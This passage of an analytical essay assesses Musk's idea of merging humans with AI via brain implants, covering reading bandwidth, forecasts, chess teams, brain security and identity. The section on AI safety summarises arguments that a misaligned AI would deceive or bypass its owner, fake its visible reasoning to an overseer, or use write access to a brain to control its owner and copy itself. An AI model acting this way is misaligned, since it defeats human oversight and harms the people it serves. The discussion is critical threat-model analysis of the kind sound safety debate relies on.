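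He is less certain than Zheng and Meister that there is no faster, hidden stream of thought. He calls the size of any such stream an empirical question, which seems right, but offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that it is very fast. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold over evolution, yet their main rhythms kept similar frequencies, possibly because every brain had to match its timing to muscles that work at much the same speed. This is suggestive at best, because a rhythm doesn't measure how much someone is thinking.

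### Reading what an AI writes

Faster output would not by itself keep a person level with an AI, because the person also has to follow what the AI is doing. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 6,000 words in a minute. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 30,000 bits. At the reading rates in the table, a person would need 11 minutes to read them at 45 bits per second, or 18 minutes at 28 bits per second. Eight hours of this output would take between 89 and 143 hours to read. A team of AI agents would produce many times more.

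The eye could take in the words much faster than that, since even Bostrom's estimate of the retina's data rate is more than 200,000 times the top reading rate. The delay comes from understanding them. Skimming helps a little. Speed readers can reach about 60 characters per second, but they understand less. A person could instead ask for a 300-word summary and read it in under a minute, but they would have to trust the AI to decide what to leave out. This doesn't require an implant, and people already manage large organisations this way.

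Supporters of merging would object that a merged person wouldn't need to read. In the later stages that Naam described to Urban, an answer would arrive like a memory. This would avoid the reading bottleneck if it worked, but the implant would have to write knowledge into the brain, and Bostrom's point about the lack of a common format fully applies to that. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a skill such as piano playing, because it depends on the player's own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. He deliberately leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas are different. No implant has yet written a fact into anyone's memory, so there is no data on how well this would work.

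Computers keep getting faster. Zheng and Meister imagine that once the last human driver has retired, roads will be rebuilt for self-driving cars that process thousands of bits per second. They write that people should then stay off those roads, just as snails should avoid highways.

### Forecasts for implants and for AI

Even if a very fast implant would help, it would have to arrive in time. In April 2017, Musk told Urban that he expected healthy people to be using the devices in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. He added that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. Naam thought it might take 50 years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to have one, though he told Wait But Why that he hoped he was wrong.

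As of early December 2026, no healthy person is known to have a brain implant for augmentation, and Neuralink's pivotal trial is only for people paralysed by ALS. Musk's ten-year forecast expires in April 2027 and will almost certainly prove wrong. Naam's forecast could still prove too early or too late, but events so far have supported it.

AI, by contrast, seems to be advancing faster than expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones working without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR, which evaluates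 AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably accounted for some 80% of the speed-up.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Neuralink's speech trial takes a year just to check each participant for harm.

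These forecasts could easily be wrong. They lean heavily on one estimate about one company, METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace was plausible, and Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that there are many sceptics. But the forecasts would have to be wrong by a great deal for the implant to come first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast is slower than Cotra's extrapolation, now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Naam's fifty years end in 2067.

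Superhuman AI researchers might well shorten that wait by speeding up neuroscience, but the implants they helped design would arrive after the machines that Musk wanted people to be ready for.

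## Whether merging would make AI safe

Musk also claims that joining an AI to a person makes the AI safe. That claim would need defending even if fast, safe implants arrived in time for everyone who wants one.

### The AI's aims

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction with AI. niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, had looked for an account of how merging would make AI safe and found none more thorough than Urban's. A person with an implant could rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings, but so can a person with a keyboard. If those methods don't give the AI good aims, using them faster won't either. The gain is also temporary, because if an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes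 twice as capable.

A close connection might not be stable, because an AI with the wrong aims would have a reason to deceive or bypass an owner who could interfere with it. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't pursue a goal to the utmost. In the first case, the AI's safety doesn't come from the implant.

Musk's comparison with the limbic system and the cortex was meant to answer this, since the cortex is the more intelligent of the two and still serves the limbic system's drives. niplav objects that the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser with different goals from the cortex's. This reverses the layers in Musk's comparison, but the objection still holds when they are switched back. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same bodies, emotions help determine what the cortex learns to seek, and both die if the body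 starves, so the cortex is not a separate agent wired to the limbic system. Even with a faster link, a company would still train the AI separately and for its own purposes, and the AI could keep running after its owner died.

The relationship between the cortex and the limbic system isn't very reassuring, even within one person. People use contraception to enjoy sex without the children it evolved to produce. In Wait But Why, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf expects brain interfaces to give people the pleasure of chocolate cake while they eat something more nutritious. This would reward the limbic system while the person ate what the cortex had chosen. If a superintelligent layer treated the cortex the same way, people might feel they were getting everything they wanted while the AI pursued something else.

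A supporter of merging can answer that a fast link would at least let people correct an AI sooner. niplav takes this argument seriously. A connected person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and catch it concealing a plan. Designers could also leave long-term planning to the person and confine the AI to short-term tasks. These uses would go beyond faster input, but the person would have to keep up with the AI, which is doubtful given how slowly people process information. The AI's visible reasoning would also have to match its actual reasoning, and an AI that understood its overseer well might be able to fake what it shows.

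Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point about teams of people and AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). A team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so the enthusiasm for teamwork draws attention to the alignment problem. But Russell writes that "highlighting the problem is not the same as solving it".

### Competition and the chess teams

A person merged with a perfectly well-behaved AI could still face an AI that someone else built to work alone. niplav points out that the less capable partner limits what the pair can do. Once the AI overtakes the person, the person holds the pair back, and a company or an army that leaves people out can move faster.

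Chess players have already tried teaming up with computers. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted Advanced Chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. The program was to calculate and check tactics while the person planned ahead. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that this worked very well for a while, and that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, mixed teams did better than the best people and the best programs alone. The programs were already stronger than any human, but players said they had learned where their own judgement was better.

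Correspondence chess is a more recent example. Players have days for each move, and *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* explains that the rules fully permit chess programs. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, once spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a pawn by one square, in a sequence he thought no computer would find, but the game was still a draw. He won only two games in the championship final, one because an opponent entered the wrong move and the other because an opponent withdrew. The next final began in 2022, and the ICCF, the sport's world federation, declared it finished in August 2025. One count found 126 draws and no wins.

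The human players may still contribute something despite so many draws. Engines defend so well that a player with a better idea may be unable to win with it, and no engine enters these finals alone for comparison. Still, even if Edwards's 38 moves were an improvement, they didn't change the result.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against reading this history as simply the success or failure of teamwork, because people can contribute elsewhere as machines improve. It also points out that a person with an engine may play much better than the same person without one, yet no better than the engine alone. Supporters of merging tend to miss this distinction. An implant could greatly improve its owner's abilities and still leave the pair with no advantage over an AI working by itself.

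In a simulation, Shoresh did find that a team could in principle be much stronger than either member alone. He paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves, and trained a network to recognise when each had the advantage. Human-style moves may therefore still be useful. But a program stood in for the human, and another chose between the two players, so the result does little to show that a person has to be present.

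People could stay involved simply by insisting on it. Human chess remains popular, and its organisers ban engines. Governments might likewise require a person to approve an AI's important decisions. As an encouraging precedent, Russell notes that scientists have almost entirely refrained from making genetic changes to embryos that future generations would inherit, despite the potential benefits. He Jiankui's announcement in 2018 that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births, caused an international outcry. Russell says AI is harder to restrain, because editing embryos takes specialised equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a branch of medicine that authorities already watch closely.

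A law that kept people involved would have to bind everyone who builds powerful AI, whether or not they have implants. If governments could enforce such a law, they could also restrict dangerous AI directly, and the law rather than the implants would keep people safe.

### Billions of Supermen

Musk hoped that billions of merged people would hold one another in check, as a planet full of Supermen would contain any one of them. Urban adds that AI with so many owners would have varied goals, so people would be less likely to lose control of all of it. This would be an improvement on one AI with one owner.

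But such checks work only against attacks that others can stop. One Superman can restrain another, but an engineered virus might spread around the world before anyone knew who had released it. Among billions of owners, some would attempt such an attack, and the defenders would have to stop every one. Supporters can fairly reply that the defenders would have AI too, and that any widely available AI creates this problem, with or without implants. Urban expected some "sickening atrocities" but thought well-meaning people would come out ahead, as he believed they had with earlier technologies. That record is a poor guide to weapons that could end civilisation, because such a failure would leave nobody to record it.

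The billions of people who merged would also need roughly equal powers. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, warn that augmentation could widen the digital divide, since some people couldn't afford it and would have no school or employer to provide it. Free devices wouldn't completely solve this, because brain activity varies between people, so interfaces may work better for some than for others. niplav thinks trying to make people superintelligent would most likely produce a small augmented group, who might become "drunk with power". Such a group would pose the same problem as the lone Superman whom Musk wanted to avoid.

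### Writing to the brain

Hackers who broke into an implant that only reads the brain could steal private information. Urban warned that if the implant could also write to the brain, a clever hacker might change people's thoughts, votes or identity without their knowing. He expected a giant "brain security" industry to develop in response.

niplav argues that a misaligned AI could more easily take control of its owner, and use them to start more copies of itself, if it had write access to their nervous system. People have some natural defences against manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it, but they have none against false signals among their nerve cells. A device that could only read brain signals would remove this danger, but it would also rule out merging as Musk describes it.

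Erler and Müller recommend security standards and legal liability for manufacturers. These would help, but interfaces are hard to certify. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) attacked programs that decode brain activity recorded from the scalp. At one level of deliberate interference, a decoder's accuracy fell by 25.7%, while its mathematical safety certificate remained valid for all nine people whose data he used. The certificate limited how much the decoder's output could change but didn't guarantee that the output would still be correct. Laboratory attacks on scalp recordings are only weak evidence about implants, but an implant's decoder could have the same flaw.

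Jack Rafferty (2021) worries more about governments than about hackers. He calls advanced brain-computer interfaces an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a permanent catastrophe more likely without being one itself. He fears they could make totalitarian rule permanent. Totalitarian regimes fall when foreign enemies conquer them, or when their subjects or officials turn against them. Nuclear weapons already deter conquest, and implants could prevent revolt by revealing hostile thoughts to the state, which could then stimulate the brain to punish those thoughts or stop them from forming. Free countries would still occasionally become dictatorships, as they do now, but they would never become free again.

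A simple model shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose that in each century a fraction *a* of free countries become dictatorships, and a fraction *b* of dictatorships become free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at:

b / (a + b)

If both fractions are 10%, half of all countries are free. If implants cut *b* to 1%, the share falls to about 9%. It reaches zero, as Rafferty predicts, only if no dictatorship ever falls. The model ignores wars and alliances, but it suggests that implants could do terrible damage even if some dictatorships still fell.

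No state is close to being able to control people through brain implants. It would need implants in nearly everyone, and they would have to identify particular thoughts and reliably alter emotions. Neuralink has about thirty participants, who mostly use their implants to move cursors. But Musk's plan would put two-way implants in billions of people, so a future dictator would already have much of the necessary system in place.

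Rafferty considers banning or stigmatising non-medical implants and encouraging non-surgical consumer devices that mainly read brain activity, though he admits that good ones might only increase demand for the dangerous kind. He also suggests that an electromagnetic pulse could disable implants and liberate their users, but this would be hard on people who by then did much of their thinking with the device.

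### Who survives, and who decides

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive a radical merger. In a 2019 article for the *Financial Times*, she warned that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind", as The Next Web (2019) reported. She gives her reasons at greater length in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*.

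Whether a person could survive merging with AI depends on what a person is. If people are essentially their brains, they cannot survive having their brains replaced by chips. If they are essentially patterns of memories and ways of thinking, as many enthusiasts for merging believe, they could survive in different hardware that preserved the pattern. Schneider challenges the pattern view with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanner and still has the tumour. The android has his pattern and believes it is Jake, but only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern isn't enough. Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man in the scanner does.

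This is a strong argument against copying people into computers, but Musk proposes adding a layer to a living brain, and someone with an implant stays on the same continuous path. Her broader worry, that too many changes could leave a different person behind, fits his proposal better. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted by Russell, expects human thinking to be mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or 2040s. If the AI does nearly all the thinking, the merger may not have saved much of the original person. But people also change a great deal between childhood and old age, and philosophers disagree about how much change makes someone a different person. Schneider (2019) argues in *The Future of the Mind* that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to settle such questions.

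A person might also survive the merger but no longer make the decisions. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, presents a model of this. In simplified notation, let B be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. F cannot exceed B, because the brain has to handle it. A person's capacity for genuine consent, C, rises with both:

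C = g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B)

The limit on the right depends only on the brain, so improving the machine does not raise it. Kitamura concludes that implants alone will not be enough to compete with AI as it keeps improving.

The conclusion depends on Kitamura's starting assumption that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's own brain. Anyone who accepts Musk's account of the AI as part of the person will reject this assumption, and the equations contain no argument against their view. Kitamura exempts brain organoids (brain tissue grown from stem cells) from the limit when they are added to a person's brain. Kitamura therefore counts added tissue as part of the person and added electronics as foreign, a distinction that Musk disputes.

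Erler and Müller discuss the extended mind thesis, a controversial theory that favours Musk. According to the thesis, a device can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult, and provides information that the person accepts more or less automatically. The last condition is a problem for safety, because people who automatically accept what an AI tells them cannot also be checking it for mistakes. The owner therefore becomes less useful as a safeguard as a merger approaches Musk's ideal, in which the AI's conclusions feel like the owner's own.

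### Surgery as the price of survival

Russell is fairly open-minded about whether the engineering could work. He notes that brains learned to use cochlear implants and robot arms without anyone fully understanding the neural code, and that they might do the same with extra memory. But he dislikes the strategy, writing that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

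Musk might well agree, since he took up merging only after giving up hope of stopping superintelligence. If he was right to give up, a drastic remedy may be better than none. But some people would refuse implant surgery, and others would be too ill or too young for it. A defence that works only for people with implants would leave the rest unprotected or push them into surgery, whereas an AI that was safe to begin with would protect them too.

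### Two narrower uses for implants

Implants might help with alignment even if nobody merges with AI. One proposal is to use them to make a few researchers intelligent enough to solve alignment. niplav suggests that an implant might let them hold about eleven items in working memory instead of seven, or pass a complicated idea to a colleague without explaining it. This approach would avoid most of the objections to merging, since the researchers wouldn't need a link to a dangerous AI and nobody else would need surgery.

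Augmented researchers would have to finish their work before anyone built superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an international halt to its development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), see such researchers as one of the better hopes for using the time a halt would provide. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed methods of augmentation in 2024, thought that selecting or editing the genes of embryos was more promising than implants. But the children would have to grow up first, and Musk rejected genetics because of that delay.

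Implants that make people more intelligent might also help them build dangerous AI sooner. Most of those developing it are already very intelligent, as niplav observes, and implants could speed up their work as much as that of safety researchers. A company could sell its devices only to people working on safety, but it would give up nearly all its customers.

The second proposal is to use brain recordings to train AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research plan by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, lists this among several ways neuroscience might help. They hope that AI could acquire some of the qualities that let people act sensibly in unfamiliar situations. niplav describes a more direct method, in which an AI shows a person possible outcomes, reads from their brain how desirable each one seems, and looks for ways to bring about the ones the person prefers. Both methods only require reading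 brain activity, and a limited number of volunteers could provide the data.

The recordings might not contain what the AI needs. niplav doubts that the brain keeps people's ultimate values separate from their habits and plans in any form an AI could use. A feeling of approval is also an imperfect guide to what someone would want on reflection, and an AI trained to produce that feeling might do so without giving people the things that normally cause it. Bindra encountered a much simpler case of training for the wrong thing. When he trained a decoder to reproduce the shape of brain signals over time more accurately, it became worse at reproducing their frequencies.

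Privacy is a smaller problem. In another of Bindra's tests, a program identified which person a recording came from 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing, even though the recording had been processed for a different task. Volunteers can at least know about this risk before they agree to it. If the recordings did make an AI safer, people without implants would benefit as much as people with them.
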